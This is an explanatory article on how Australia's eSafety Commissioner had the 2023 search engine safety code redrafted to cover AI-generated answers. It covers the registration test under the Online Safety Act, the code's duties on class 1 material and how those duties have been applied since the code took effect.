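# How Australia's eSafety Commissioner had the search engine code redrafted to cover generative AI (2023)

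## How an Australian online safety code becomes law

In 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, postponed its decision on a draft code of rules for search engines. Microsoft and Google had announced that they would build generative AI (software that composes text, images and other material on request) into search, and the draft did not cover it. Industry associations redrafted the code. The regulator announced its approval that September in a press release, *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* (2023), and the code took effect on 12 March 2024.

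The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) is a public office, held throughout these events by Julie Inman Grant. Its powers come from the federal *Online Safety Act 2021*, which commenced on 23 January 2022. eSafety handles complaints about online bullying of children, online abuse of adults and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It also runs an "online content scheme" for illegal and restricted material. Under that scheme, it can order a company to remove a particular item, or it can use standing rules, including the codes, to govern how a whole section of the industry deals with such material.

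eSafety's power to act against individual items of material is fairly weak when applied to search engines. It can order a search engine to stop providing a link to certain material, but only if, in the previous twelve months, someone has failed to comply with a removal notice for material that the engine linked to. The order also covers only links, and an answer that the search engine writes itself may contain none, so a code matters more for those answers.

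The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, and each needs its own rules:

- social media services
- "relevant electronic services", chiefly messaging, email, dating and online games
- "designated internet services", a residual group that takes in most websites and apps as well as online file storage
- internet search engines
- app stores
- hosting services
- internet service providers
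- the makers, sellers, installers and repairers of equipment that people use to go online

The eSafety Commissioner's *Phase 1 Codes (Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) defines a search engine as a service designed to collect, organise or rank information from the World Wide Web in response to users' queries. This excludes a search box that searches only one platform's own content.

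### The material the codes cover

The 2023 codes cover what eSafety calls class 1A and class 1B material. Both labels are based on Australia's classification law, under which a Classification Board rates films, publications and computer games. The most restrictive rating is "Refused Classification", or RC. Under section 106 of the Act, class 1 material is anything the Board has rated RC or would likely rate RC. The test for films also applies to material that is not a film, publication or computer game, such as a forum post or a photograph on social media.

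The grounds for an RC rating are broad. They cover material that promotes, incites or instructs in crime or violence, and material that depicts someone who is under 18, or looks it, in a way that would probably offend a reasonable adult. They also cover material that treats sex, drugs, cruelty or violence in a way that offends generally accepted standards so badly that the Board should not classify it.

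eSafety, not Parliament, proposed the subcategories of class 1. It did so in guidance to industry, so that companies could treat the most harmful material differently from the rest. Class 1A consists of child sexual exploitation material (such as a video of the sexual abuse of a child), pro-terror material (such as a terrorist's manifesto), and extreme crime and violence material. Class 1B consists of other crime and violence material and drug-related material, such as detailed instructions for using heroin, where nothing justifies the content. A medical, scientific, educational or artistic purpose can justify it. The codes also use the abbreviations CSEM, for child sexual exploitation material as a whole, and CSAM (child sexual abuse material), for the visual depictions of abuse within it.

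Violent material can be class 1A or 1B, depending on whether its impact is "extreme", which in turn depends on factors such as detail, realism and repetition. People applying that test will sometimes disagree, so a company does not break a code merely because it put an item in a different category from the one eSafety would have chosen. Pornography that involves only consenting adults is outside both classes and has had separate codes since 2025.

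None of these definitions depends on how the material was made. The Act defines "material" to include text, data, sounds and visual images in any form or combination, and the classification rules cover depictions of anyone who "appears to be" a child. The eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), which accompanied the decision to register the search code, confirms that the definitions capture deepfakes and other synthetic material if the content otherwise meets the test. A generated image of child abuse was therefore class 1 material before the redraft, but it was still unsettled what a search company had to do about it.

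### From notice to registration

Industry writes the first draft. In September 2021, eSafety published a position paper with 11 policy positions on what the codes should contain and how industry should develop them. The formal process began on 11 April 2022, when eSafety sent notices to six industry associations covering all eight sections, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*. The notice for search went to Communications Alliance, a telecommunications body, and Digital Industry Group Inc, which represents technology companies.

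Each notice lists the matters that the code must deal with and sets a deadline at least 120 days away. Parliament had asked the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code registered for each section of the industry within six months of the scheme's start, or failing that, a standard within twelve. The six-month target was already impossible to meet when the notices went out on 11 April 2022, because the earliest deadline they could set was 9 August and the six months ended on 23 July. eSafety set a deadline of 9 September and then extended it to 18 November.

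The associations, not the regulator, run the public consultation. They must publish a draft, invite comments from the public and from companies in the section for at least 30 days, and consider the submissions. iTnews' *Online industry safety code drafts go public* reported that submissions on the eight drafts were open until 2 October 2022. At that stage, the search draft dealt with conventional search. Companies would lower offending material in the rankings and remove links when a regulator required it.

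The associations submitted the drafts on 18 November 2022. eSafety then gave them its preliminary views, a step that section 140 does not prescribe but that shaped the text a good deal. In a letter of 9 February 2023, Inman Grant (2023), in *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code*, told the two search associations that their draft was unlikely to qualify. Her objections were quite technical:

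- The draft covered "Australian end-users", defined by residency, where the Act covers anyone using the service in Australia.
- It asked for "ongoing investments" in better ranking algorithms, but a company could meet the stated minimum by testing its algorithms and publishing information, without improving anything.
- It gave companies six months to answer a request for a compliance report, so that the first report could arrive no sooner than 18 months after registration. eSafety proposed two months, and wanted more figures in the reports.

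The letter did not mention generative AI. eSafety extended the letter's 9 March deadline for a reply, and the associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March 2023. eSafety decided to register five, refused two, and reserved its decision on the search engine code.

Once eSafety is satisfied with a code, it registers the code by entering it in a public register. The eSafety Commissioner's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* gives 12 September 2023 as the search code's registration date, almost 20 months after the scheme began. The code took effect six months later. The codes themselves set this interval, which gives companies time to change their systems.

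### The section 140 test

The Commissioner can register a code only if she is satisfied that it meets the conditions in section 140 of the Act. The procedural conditions are that the association represents the industry section, has consulted properly, and has consulted the Commissioner. The code must also apply to the right companies and activities, and the wording about "Australian end-users" caused trouble with this requirement.

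To register a code that deals with matters "of substantial relevance to the community", the Commissioner must be satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" for every such matter. This substantive condition decided most of the arguments in 2023. In practice the matters are those in eSafety's original notice, which the associations repeated in nearly the same terms when they asked for registration. Two of them were that companies should have effective systems to detect class 1A material and prevent access to it, and that they should report annually on their compliance. In February 2023 Inman Grant found the search draft inadequate on these two matters, which was enough for a negative preliminary view.

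The Act does not define "appropriate community safeguards", which leaves the Commissioner wide discretion. Her discretion is wider still because the legal test is whether she is satisfied, not whether the safeguards are objectively adequate. The February letter gives some idea of how she used it. She considered current industry practice and whether the proposed measures would be effective and enforceable. On her reading, a code too vague to enforce does not provide appropriate safeguards, whatever its aims.

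If any condition is unmet, the Commissioner has no power to register the code. Lawyers say the power is not "enlivened", which is the word used in the letter. So she cannot register a draft she thinks inadequate in the hope that industry will fix it later, and section 140 does not let her rewrite it herself. She can register the text the associations submit, decline it, or invite another version. Even when every condition is met, the section provides only that she "may" register the code.

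The alternative to a code is an industry standard, which eSafety writes itself under section 145. It normally cannot start with a standard. The section applies only in certain circumstances, chiefly where the industry associations ignored a notice, where their draft lacks appropriate safeguards, or where the Commissioner has refused to register the code they submitted. The Commissioner must also consider a standard necessary or convenient, and must publish her draft for at least 30 days of comment. Unlike a code, a standard is a legislative instrument and goes before Parliament. If a code and a standard conflict, the standard prevails.

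eSafety took this route for the two codes that it refused in 2023, those for relevant electronic services and designated internet services. The resulting standards took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusals and nine months after the search code. A standard gives the regulator control of the text, but it had to begin the drafting again.

Section 145 also applies when a code has been registered for at least 180 days and the Commissioner finds it deficient. She can ask the associations to fix it within a set period and write a standard if they do not. The Commissioner's guidance gives changes in technology as one reason a code might become deficient.

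### The Head Terms and enforcement

Each code consists of a schedule for its own industry section and the Head Terms, a set of definitions and rules shared by all the codes. The six associations (BSA, AMTA, Communications Alliance, CESA, DIGI and IGEA) published the Head Terms in *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2023). If a service could fall under more than one code, the Head Terms assign it to the one that best fits its predominant purpose.

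The Head Terms also define "appropriate", a word that qualifies many of the duties in the schedules. In section 140 the Commissioner applies the word to a whole code before registration, but in the Head Terms it applies to each measure a company takes. The company must be able to demonstrate that the measure is reasonable, given the code's safety objectives, the nature, size and maturity of the service, the company's capabilities, and human rights, including free expression, privacy and the protection of children. Finding class 1A material on a service does not by itself prove a breach. Until the first anniversary of registration, a company with reasonable grounds for falling short was protected if it could satisfy eSafety that it was working towards compliance.

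Enforcement often begins with a complaint. Australians should complain to the service first, then to eSafety if that does not resolve the matter, according to a release carried by Medianet (2023) when the first five codes took effect. eSafety can also investigate on its own initiative, and can compel people to produce documents or answer questions. If it concludes that a company has breached a code, it can formally warn the company or direct it in writing to comply.

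Under section 143 of the Act, a company that breaches a code becomes liable to a civil penalty only if it then disobeys the direction, whereas breaching an industry standard carries a civil penalty straight away. After a company disobeys, eSafety can issue an infringement notice, accept an undertaking that a court can enforce, or ask a court for an injunction or a penalty. As a last resort, the Federal Court can order the provider of a social media service, messaging service, website or internet connection to stop providing it altogether, but the Act contains no equivalent for search engines.

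The maximum penalty is 500 penalty units, whose dollar value the government adjusts from time to time, and a court can order a corporation to pay up to five times as much. In June 2023, 500 units came to A$137,500, according to HSF Kramer's *Social media and online safety Australian regulation spotlight* (2023), so the maximum for a corporation was A$687,500. This matches the "nearly $700,000 per day for continuing breaches" that the eSafety Commissioner quoted when announcing the 2023 decisions. The maximum has since risen to A$49.5 million, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care*, written about the codes registered in 2025.

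## Why eSafety held back the March 2023 draft

Google and Microsoft announced plans to put generative AI into search when work on the search code was already well advanced. On 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), introduced Bard, a conversational AI service for a group of testers, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Pichai also promised AI features in Google Search that would condense information from several sources and begin rolling out "soon". The next day Microsoft (2023) launched a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing. Users could chat with it, ask it to summarise what it found on the web, or have it write an email or a travel plan.

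Inman Grant wrote to the two search associations two days later, on 9 February, and did not mention AI. The omission is easy to understand, because she was commenting on a draft they had submitted the previous November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As a result, the associations spent the next seven weeks answering objections unrelated to AI.

The industry associations held a last public consultation on the redrafted codes until 23 March. Brandon How reported in *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes* that they had accepted Inman Grant's points about "Australian end-users" and the deadline for compliance reports. AI is not among the changes the article describes. According to InnovationAus' *Online safety tsar rejects two industry codes*, Inman Grant also met the industry groups in the days before they submitted the drafts, to discuss "red line" issues. The only one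 the article names is that platforms should proactively look for child abuse and terrorist material. The associations submitted the March draft on 31 March.

AI search developed quickly over the next two months. In early April Pichai confirmed that people would be able to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, within Google Search (Fortune, 2023). On 4 May Microsoft dropped the waitlist for the new Bing and announced that users had held more than half a billion chats with it and made over 200 million images with Bing Image Creator, which Microsoft had recently built into the chat (Microsoft, 2023). In the same month Google announced the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that put an AI-written summary on the results page. Its first American users got access from 25 May (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*, 2023).

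Press coverage tended to confuse these products. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described Microsoft and Google as integrating ChatGPT and Bard into their search engines. Bing's chat was part of Bing, but it ran on an OpenAI model customised for search, not on ChatGPT. Bard was a separate service, and Google's AI in search was the Search Generative Experience. The distinction matters legally because a code for search engines does not automatically cover a separate chatbot.

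On 31 May eSafety told the associations that it was reserving its decision on the search code. According to the eSafety Commissioner's summary of reasons, eSafety told them the draft did not deal with "recently announced developments" in AI search or address the risks. Microsoft had announced Bing's AI features 16 weeks earlier. eSafety made the decision public on 1 June and asked for a revised code within four weeks.

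The associations sent a revised draft on 6 July, about a week after the four-week deadline, and another on 14 August in response to feedback from eSafety. eSafety decided on 8 September to register the August version and did so on 12 September.

### Reserved, not refused

eSafety reserved (postponed) its decision, so after 31 May the search associations still had an application before the regulator and could replace their draft with a better one. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the next step on Global Compliance News as "further review and potential registration".

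eSafety refused two other codes at the same time, those for relevant electronic services and designated internet services. The eSafety Commissioner's June release gives the main reasons. The first code did not require email services and some partially encrypted messaging services to detect and flag known child sexual abuse material, and the second did not require this of file and photo storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive. Inman Grant called these requirements "non-negotiable".

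eSafety had a fair reason to treat search differently. By June the dispute over scanning was an old one. Inman Grant had told a Senate hearing in February that eSafety had raised the problems with the codes "many times", as Brandon How reported, and industry had answered that some providers could not see the material and that the law barred others from looking for it. AI in search was a new issue. If eSafety had refused the search draft, it would have taken the job of writing the code away from the associations over something its February letter had not asked for.

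Reports that eSafety refused to register the search code are therefore imprecise. In June, iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content* correctly reported that eSafety had rejected two codes and reserved judgement on a third. But in September, iTnews' *eSafety approves new AI protections on search engines* described eSafety as "declin[ing] to register" the earlier search code. eSafety's own submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), also misdates the two refusals to September 2023, three months after they happened.

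The difference was small for the March draft itself, though. Inman Grant had publicly called it "not fit for purpose", and it is hard to see how she could have registered it after that. But reserving her decision did settle that industry rather than eSafety would write the next version.

### The argument for holding back

eSafety gave its reasons briefly. Pieced together from the June release and the September summary, the argument runs roughly as follows:

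1. Search engines will generate material as well as link to it.
2. Generated material can be class 1 material.
3. The March draft did not deal with generated material.
4. So the draft did not provide appropriate community safeguards, and the Commissioner could not register it.

The claim about search engines was already true of Bing, which by May was producing both text and images for anyone signed in with a Microsoft account. It was still a forecast for Google in Australia. Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* described the Search Generative Experience as an experiment for users in the United States, in English only. *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world* (Budaraju, 2023) announced its expansion to India and Japan at the end of August. Its successor, AI Overviews, did not launch nationwide in Australia until 29 October 2024 (Google, *Introducing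 AI Overviews in Australia, a new generative AI experience on Search*, 2024). But a code is meant to last for years, so it was reasonable for eSafety to plan for a feature that Google had publicly promised.

The best-supported step in the argument is that generated material can be class 1, because the Act's definitions cover synthetic material, including text. A chat function could in principle produce terrorist propaganda or detailed drug instructions, so the argument would hold even for a search engine that generated no images.

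But this makes the next step harder. If the Act already covered synthetic material, what was missing from the draft?

The best explanation is that the Act defines class 1 material, but a code has to set out what a search company must do about it. The duties in the earlier drafts, such as testing ranking algorithms and removing links, suited a search engine that finds other people's pages. When a search engine composes its own answer, there may be no page to demote or link to remove. The company would instead have to work on the model, for example by testing it with hostile requests or screening its output. Information Age similarly described the previous version as covering only material that search engines returned, not material they could generate.

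eSafety's own reasoning in September suggests an objection to this. The eSafety Commissioner's summary argues that, because the definition of class 1 material captures synthetic content, the code's commitments on class 1 material apply to AI output too. Why would the same not have been true in March? A duty to make abuse material harder to find through search could arguably extend to an AI answer, provided that an AI answer counts as a search result. That was the uncertain part. eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023), the registered text, removes the doubt by defining search results to include those "generated by artificial intelligence or otherwise". Without those words, a company under investigation could have argued that its chatbot's replies were something else. Inman Grant had insisted in February that a code must be clear enough to enforce, so she had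 reason to want the point in writing.

On this reading, "not fit for purpose" understates how far the March draft dealt with AI. The draft probably left it open to argument whether AI was covered, but it had no measures designed for the technology.

### How much evidence of harm there was

The last step in eSafety's argument is that the gap in the draft meant it lacked appropriate safeguards. That depends on how serious the risk was, and eSafety offered little evidence or argument on this point in public.

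In the June release, Inman Grant said that reports to eSafety of child sexual exploitation and abuse material had risen 285 per cent in the first three months of 2023, compared with the same months of 2022. The figure covers all reports of such material, however it was made, and she cited it when explaining why she had refused the other two codes. It could hardly have measured the effect of AI search, because Bing's new features were in a limited preview for the second half of that quarter and Google had not yet released its own to the public.

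Her comments in September were more relevant. "We are seeing 'synthetic' child abuse material come through," she said, in remarks quoted by Information Age, and she added that terrorist organisations were already using generative AI to make propaganda. This is evidence that offenders were using generative AI, but it does not identify the tools. Openly available image models seem a likelier source than search engines, because people can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards. Bing users had to sign in and send each request to Microsoft, which could block it. Microsoft also wrote that it was working with OpenAI on safeguards against harmful content, though this is the company's description of its own product. Neither eSafety's June release nor its September summary cites a case in which a search engine had generated child abuse or terrorist material.

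The decision was therefore precautionary, which section 140 allows. The test is whether a code has adequate safeguards, and the Commissioner can find that it lacks them before any failure occurs. One of the matters the code had to deal with was preventing access to class 1A material, which means acting before harm occurs.

The timetable was also a reason to hold the draft back. If eSafety had registered it on 16 June with the other five codes and left AI for later, the 180-day wait would have prevented it from using its power to act on a deficient code until 13 December. The associations might have volunteered an amendment sooner, but eSafety would have had much less leverage over them than in June, when they wanted a decision.

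### Industry's reaction and the cost of the delay

The associations did not fight the decision in public. On 1 June, Communications Alliance (2023) welcomed the registration of five codes and said it would keep working with eSafety on a revised search code. It objected mildly to the refusal of two other codes, arguing that they had also been "worthy of registration", but made no such complaint about search. This is unsurprising, since the search companies had kept the right to propose their own rules, and the likely alternative was a standard, which carried more immediate penalties.

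When eSafety approved the code in September, a Digital Industry Group Inc spokesperson said the industry had worked hard to reflect developments in AI, "codifying best practices" (*Australia to require AI-made child abuse material be removed from search results*, Reuters via RNZ, 2023). If the code mostly formalised what the companies already did, that would help explain why they accepted it so readily, and the redraft would have changed their behaviour less than the announcement implied.

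Jennifer Duxbury, who led the drafting for Digital Industry Group Inc, argued more broadly in Information Age that codes written by industry draw on the expertise of the companies building the technology, and can adapt as it changes because they rest on principles instead of detailed rules. The March draft fits that argument poorly. Microsoft, one of those companies, had AI search on the market seven weeks before the associations submitted the draft, and in the regulator's view the draft's principles did not cover it.

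Reserving the decision also delayed enforcement. The five codes that eSafety registered in June took effect on 16 December 2023, and the search code followed 87 days later, on 12 March 2024. In between, search companies had no enforceable code even for the ordinary part of their business, such as removing links to known abuse material, though they could still do this voluntarily. But the delay was short compared with the wait for the two industry standards.

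### Whether Australia was first

Inman Grant said in September that she believed the Australian rules were "the first regulatory tools of their kind" to cover illegal AI-generated content in search. The claim is defensible if read narrowly.

Regulators elsewhere had acted on generative AI earlier. On 31 March 2023, the day the Australian associations submitted their draft, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until late April. The authority also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. But the case concerned one company's chatbot, was brought mainly under privacy law, and set no rules for search engines.

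China is a stronger counterexample. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, more than three weeks before eSafety approved the search code. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, a description that doesn't exclude search engines, and require providers to act against illegal output. From late August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act required Google Search and Bing to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content, though lawmakers had not written those duties with AI answers in mind.

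Australia can claim an early set of rules written specifically for AI built into search engines and aimed at illegal content. But the Chinese and European rules were already in force when eSafety approved the code, and Australia's did not take effect until the following March.

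## What the redrafted code requires of AI in search

The search code covers AI mainly through its definitions. In the registered text published by eSafety, the definition of "search results" includes AI-generated results and lists text links, image thumbnails, video links, maps, "longer form" results such as answers and summaries, or "any other material". According to a note, longer results can include AI-generated images and video. Most of the code's safety duties concern material that is accessible "in search results", so this definition extends them to material that a search engine generates itself.

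The code also defines "material" to include AI-generated material, as a note confirms. "Models" include large language models, multimodal foundation models (which can handle images or sound as well as text) and other AI models. "Search functionality" means the algorithms that index the web, together with any models that return results in response to queries. A language model that helps to return results is therefore part of the search functionality, and a company can't argue that it is a separate product.

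### Which AI features the code covers

The code applies to features built into both the search functionality and the user interface of a search engine. It excludes standalone applications and tools, which fall under whichever other code or standard best fits their purpose. In borderline cases, whether the feature is meant to produce search results also matters.

This rule is in a note to clause 2, and clause 6 makes "guidance and notes" non-binding. Clause 6 probably refers only to the notes in the table of measures, because it describes them as advice on how to implement a measure. Even without the scope note, AI answers would still be covered, because the definition of search results is in the main text.

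**An AI answer above Google's links.** The text settles this one. The answer is a longer form search result, and the code applies.

The code clearly applies to the chat panel inside Bing when it answers questions from the web. Microsoft also promoted the chat for writing emails, which few people would call search results, and the code does not directly address this use. The better reading is that the code still applies, because its scope rule concerns whole features rather than individual outputs, and the phrase "any other material" is broad. Otherwise, a user could take the panel outside the code by rewording a question as a writing task.

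The code excludes Bard's separate site as a standalone application. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) later listed factors for telling a company's services apart: whether each has its own sign-up process and terms, how users reach it, and how closely the functions are integrated. If Google had put the same chatbot in a panel on its results page, the search code would probably have covered the panel but not the separate site, which means one model can be subject to two sets of rules.

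It is unclear whether the code covers a general chatbot that searches the web. A search engine's "sole or primary purpose" must be to let people search its index of the web. A chatbot that people use mostly for writing and programming would fail that test, and it may have no index of its own. However, the definition says that a search engine "includes" a service that meets these conditions, which arguably leaves room for others. eSafety's *How to assess which Online Safety Codes and Standards apply*, published in April 2026, tells companies to consider how people actually use a service as well as its stated purpose. If most users came to treat a chatbot as their search engine, its owner would find it harder to argue that the search code did not apply.

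When one company licenses its search functionality to another, the code makes the licensor responsible if it keeps legal or operational control of that functionality. A licensee with no such control is not a "provider" and has no duties under the code. This complicates eSafety's announcement, repeated by the Australian Government, that the code covers DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, because both have long taken many of their web results from Bing. For those results, the duties may fall on Microsoft. But "search functionality" includes AI models that generate answers. A licensee that adds AI answers using a model it controls would therefore probably become a provider, at least for that feature, although the code does not say so expressly.

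### The duties

All search engines have the same risk profile under the code, so a small one has nearly the same list of duties as Google. (The exception is measure 6, on sharing information about child exploitation material, which applies only above 500,000 monthly users in Australia.) The provisions that matter most for AI are these:

| Provision | What the company must do | How firm the duty is |
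|---|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Review the risk from features added since 9 March 2023, and reduce it | Review compulsory; "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk |
| Measure 1 | Improve its models so that class 1A material is harder to find | "Appropriate steps" |
| Measure 2(b) | Keep CSAM out of AI answers | "Appropriate steps" |
| Measure 4 | Review a risky new feature before launch, and reduce the risk | Review compulsory; "reasonable steps" to reduce the risk |
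| Measure 5 | Limit class 1B material, including in AI answers | "Appropriate" policies and mitigations |
| Measure 8 | Update eSafety on significant changes | Compulsory, but mostly on request |
| Measure 9(c) | Make clear when users are dealing with AI | Compulsory "where relevant" |
| Measure 16(f) | Explain how AI features protect users from class 1A and 1B material | Compulsory "where relevant" |
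| Measure 17 | Report on compliance | Compulsory on request |

Clause 5 covered features already in use when the code took effect. Each company had to review the risk that class 1A and 1B material was accessible in its results, focusing on riskier features added since 9 March 2023. The associations may have chosen that date because it was Inman Grant's deadline for them to answer her February objections. Microsoft had launched Bing's chat earlier, on 7 February, so it could have argued that its review need not focus on the chat. That argument is weak, because the review had to cover the risk in search results generally, and Microsoft opened the chat to everyone only after 9 March.

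The reviewers had to consider what the AI features were for, whether people could use them to generate class 1A or 1B material, and what datasets the company had used to train them. Training data matters because a model trained on images of abuse may be better able to produce them. But the code does not require a company to remove anything from its training data or disclose its contents.

Measure 1 contains most of the technical work. A company must regularly review or test how well its algorithms keep class 1A material out of results, and adjust them where appropriate. This largely meets Inman Grant's earlier complaint that a company could comply by testing without improving anything. The measure also calls for "appropriate mitigations" and gives four examples:

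- tuning, which means further training to change how a model responds
- classifiers, which are programs that screen requests or outputs for prohibited material
- adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- meta prompts, which are standing instructions that the company gives the model before it deals with the user's request

The company can choose among these or use something else. It must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks from synthetic material that people can reach through the search engine, which would include AI images on other people's websites. It must also research technology that helps users identify deepfake images, though it does not have to release any.

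Measure 2(a) requires companies to delist or block "known CSAM", meaning images that a child protection organisation has verified and recorded in a database. Matching against the database can catch copies of those images, but not newly generated ones. Measure 2(b) requires appropriate steps to ensure that AI features do not return any CSAM, so companies also need some way to recognise or prevent images that are not in the database.

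However, measure 2(b) names only CSAM, which is visual, so it would not cover terrorist propaganda or a chatbot's written description of child abuse. Both are still class 1A material, so measure 1 and the general duty in measure 2 apply to them, but no specific duty directed at AI answers does.

For class 1B material, such as detailed drug instructions, measure 5 requires companies to invest in improving their models and to adopt mitigations for longer answers. The guidance suggests that a search engine could keep a page's content out of its AI summaries by using the same signals that rank the page as "lowest quality". This is a sensible use of existing search technology, but it would do little to stop a model from producing instructions from its training alone.

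Measures 8 and 17 give eSafety little early information. A company must update eSafety on changes that significantly affect risk, but for a feature that increases risk, the deadline is 42 days after eSafety asks in writing. Otherwise the update can wait for the next compliance report. Under eSafety's 2025 guidance, it is good practice to give notice before the change, or at least within two weeks of it, but the code does not require this.

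Search engine providers must submit compliance reports only when eSafety requests them, at most once every 12 months. eSafety got the two-month response time it wanted, but the 18-month wait for the first report remained. The reports must give the volume of child exploitation and pro-terror material that the search engine flagged and dealt with, but they need not separate AI-generated material from the rest.

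### An example: adding an image generator

If a search engine added an image generator to its results page in 2025, users could type a description and get a new picture alongside the usual links. The code would apply because the generator would be part of the interface and return images in response to queries.

Before launch, the company must decide whether the generator "significantly increases risk". It could hardly decide otherwise, because the generator might create new abuse images, whereas a conventional search engine can lead people to existing ones. Measure 4 therefore requires the company to review the risk before launch and take reasonable steps to reduce any additional risk. The company does not need eSafety's approval or have to send eSafety the review.

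eSafety's guidance is confusing on this point. Its December 2025 edition includes a table of codes that require a risk assessment before a material change, and marks this code as having no such requirement. That looks like a mistake, since measure 4 plainly contains one and the eSafety Commissioner listed it in the 2023 summary of reasons. eSafety updated the guidance in September 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* page.

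Clause 5 of the code lists things to consider in a review, including training data, but the list formally applies only to the initial review, and Measure 4 does not repeat it. eSafety still cites the list in its guidance when it tells companies to consider the risks of integrated AI features, so a careful company would work through it again.

To comply, a search company might refuse certain requests, run a classifier over each image before showing it, and have testers look for ways around both. The code does not require anything that Australian law prohibits, so the company would not have to produce abuse images to prove that its filters work.

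At launch, the company must make clear that users are dealing with AI and publish information about how the feature protects them. It also needs a way to receive feedback and respond to reports. The code's older provisions don't fit AI output well. Measure 10 requires a process for users to ask the company to delist "pages", but a generated picture may not be on any page. A complaint about such a picture fits better under measure 13, which covers reports of illegal material "in search results".

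After launch, the company must continue to test and improve the system, and keep records of its compliance measures for two years. If it finds child exploitation material and believes in good faith that this is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia, it must tell police or a suitable child protection body within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. eSafety can ask about the new feature at any time, subject to the 42-day deadline.

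If a user gets past the filters and generates an abuse image, the company has not necessarily breached the code. eSafety would have to look at whether the company's precautions were reasonable for its size and abilities. The company would have a good defence if it had tested the generator, screened its output and fixed the weakness quickly, but a much weaker one if it had launched with no output filter when its competitors all used them.

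### Is it a ban?

Some news reports described stricter requirements. *Search engine rules to ban AI-generated abuse images* (Dudley-Nicholson) said the code would "ban" the use of search companies' AI tools to produce deepfake versions of child abuse and terrorist material. *New code will require AI-made child abuse & terrorist material be removed* (Butler, 2023) said technology companies would have to "stamp out" such material on AI-powered search engines.

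eSafety's own language became stronger too. In September 2023 its release described steps to "reduce the risk" of such material. When the code took effect the following March, eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* stated that companies must "ensure" that nobody misuses their AI to create deepfakes of it. The word "ensure" does appear in measure 2(b), but after the words "take appropriate steps to". A company has to make a reasonable effort to prevent the result, and does not guarantee it.

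Inman Grant also told Dudley-Nicholson that the code helps ensure that a key gateway to the material "is closed". But according to a note to measure 1, someone who already has the address of a specific item, or searches in a way that targets its location, may still find it.

The AI duties are mandatory, though they don't amount to a ban. The Head Terms by BSA, AMTA, Communications Alliance, CESA, DIGI and IGEA allow that it may sometimes be reasonable for a company to adopt no measures, but they separately require it to adopt every minimum measure that applies. The AI duties above are all minimum measures, except clause 5, which is a direct requirement. A company must also be able to demonstrate that its measures are reasonable, so it can't wait for eSafety to prove that they aren't.

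The code's main weakness is that it sets no numerical standards, such as an acceptable failure rate or a minimum accuracy for classifiers, and gives no schedule for testing beyond "regularly". Two companies could reach quite different levels of safety and both argue that their steps were appropriate.

Some of this flexibility is justified. No known method guarantees that a generative model will never produce prohibited material, so an absolute duty would put even a careful company in breach after a single failure. The company might then withdraw the feature in Australia or refuse many legitimate requests. The risk of refusing legitimate requests is greatest for terrorism, violence and drugs, where news reporting or medical information can resemble the prohibited material. It is much smaller for CSAM, which has almost no legitimate use in a search result, and this may be why CSAM has its own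 measure.

The Head Terms give another reason for flexible measures, which is the need to adapt to new technology. A code that required meta prompts in 2023 might have tied companies to a method that later became obsolete. In her February letter, Inman Grant accepted the need to balance flexibility against enforceability. eSafety also aims its enforcement at systemic failures more than isolated incidents, which suits a duty to run a reasonable system.

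But these arguments support flexibility about methods. They aren't reasons to let a company launch a risky feature without telling the regulator, or to let it leave AI-generated material out of its reports as a separate count. Firmer rules on both would have left engineers free to choose their safeguards while giving eSafety a better chance of finding out whether they worked. The public has even less information, because measure 17 only requires search engines to send their reports to eSafety, which does not intend to publish them. Dudley-Nicholson reported that search engines would have to "publish annual reports", and the measure's heading uses similar words.

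## How the code has been applied, extended and marked for repeal

The search code took effect on 12 March 2024, but eSafety had to wait another year for its first compliance reports. Companies still working towards compliance lost their first-year protection on 12 September 2024.

Google launched AI Overviews in Australia the following month, so the feature had no such protection. But eSafety could not get a compliance report from Google for another four months.

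### What is known about compliance

Because eSafety does not intend to publish the compliance reports, the public has to rely on enforcement action or on figures eSafety collects under its other powers.

eSafety released one such set of figures in March 2025. Google had told it of 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini, its chatbot, and 86 reports of suspected AI-generated child exploitation material. The reports came from around the world between April 2023 and February 2024. eSafety had obtained the figures under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a separate part of Australia's online safety rules under which it can require companies to answer questions about their safety practices.

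These figures are relevant to the risk that eSafety had identified in 2023 with little public evidence, because they suggest that people were at least trying to misuse a large company's chatbot despite its safeguards. However, they count complaints, not confirmed cases. They also do not show whether Google complied with the search code, because they concern a standalone service, which the code excludes, and a period that ended before the code took effect.

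A single bad AI answer is unlikely to lead to a public case, since eSafety concentrates on systemic failures. eSafety repeated this policy for its newer codes on age-restricted material in a March 2026 release carried by Medianet.

### Standalone chatbots and the 2024 standards

A standalone chatbot is usually a "designated internet service", so it falls under one of the two standards that eSafety wrote after its 2023 refusals. That standard took effect in December 2024. For the nine months before then, an enforceable code on illegal material covered a company's AI search panel, but no code or standard covered its separate chatbot.

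The standard for designated internet services has one category for "high impact" generative AI, which broadly means services that people could use to produce material in the most restricted classifications, and another for platforms that distribute AI models. The search code has no category for such platforms, which matters because people may be able to remove the safeguards from a model they download.

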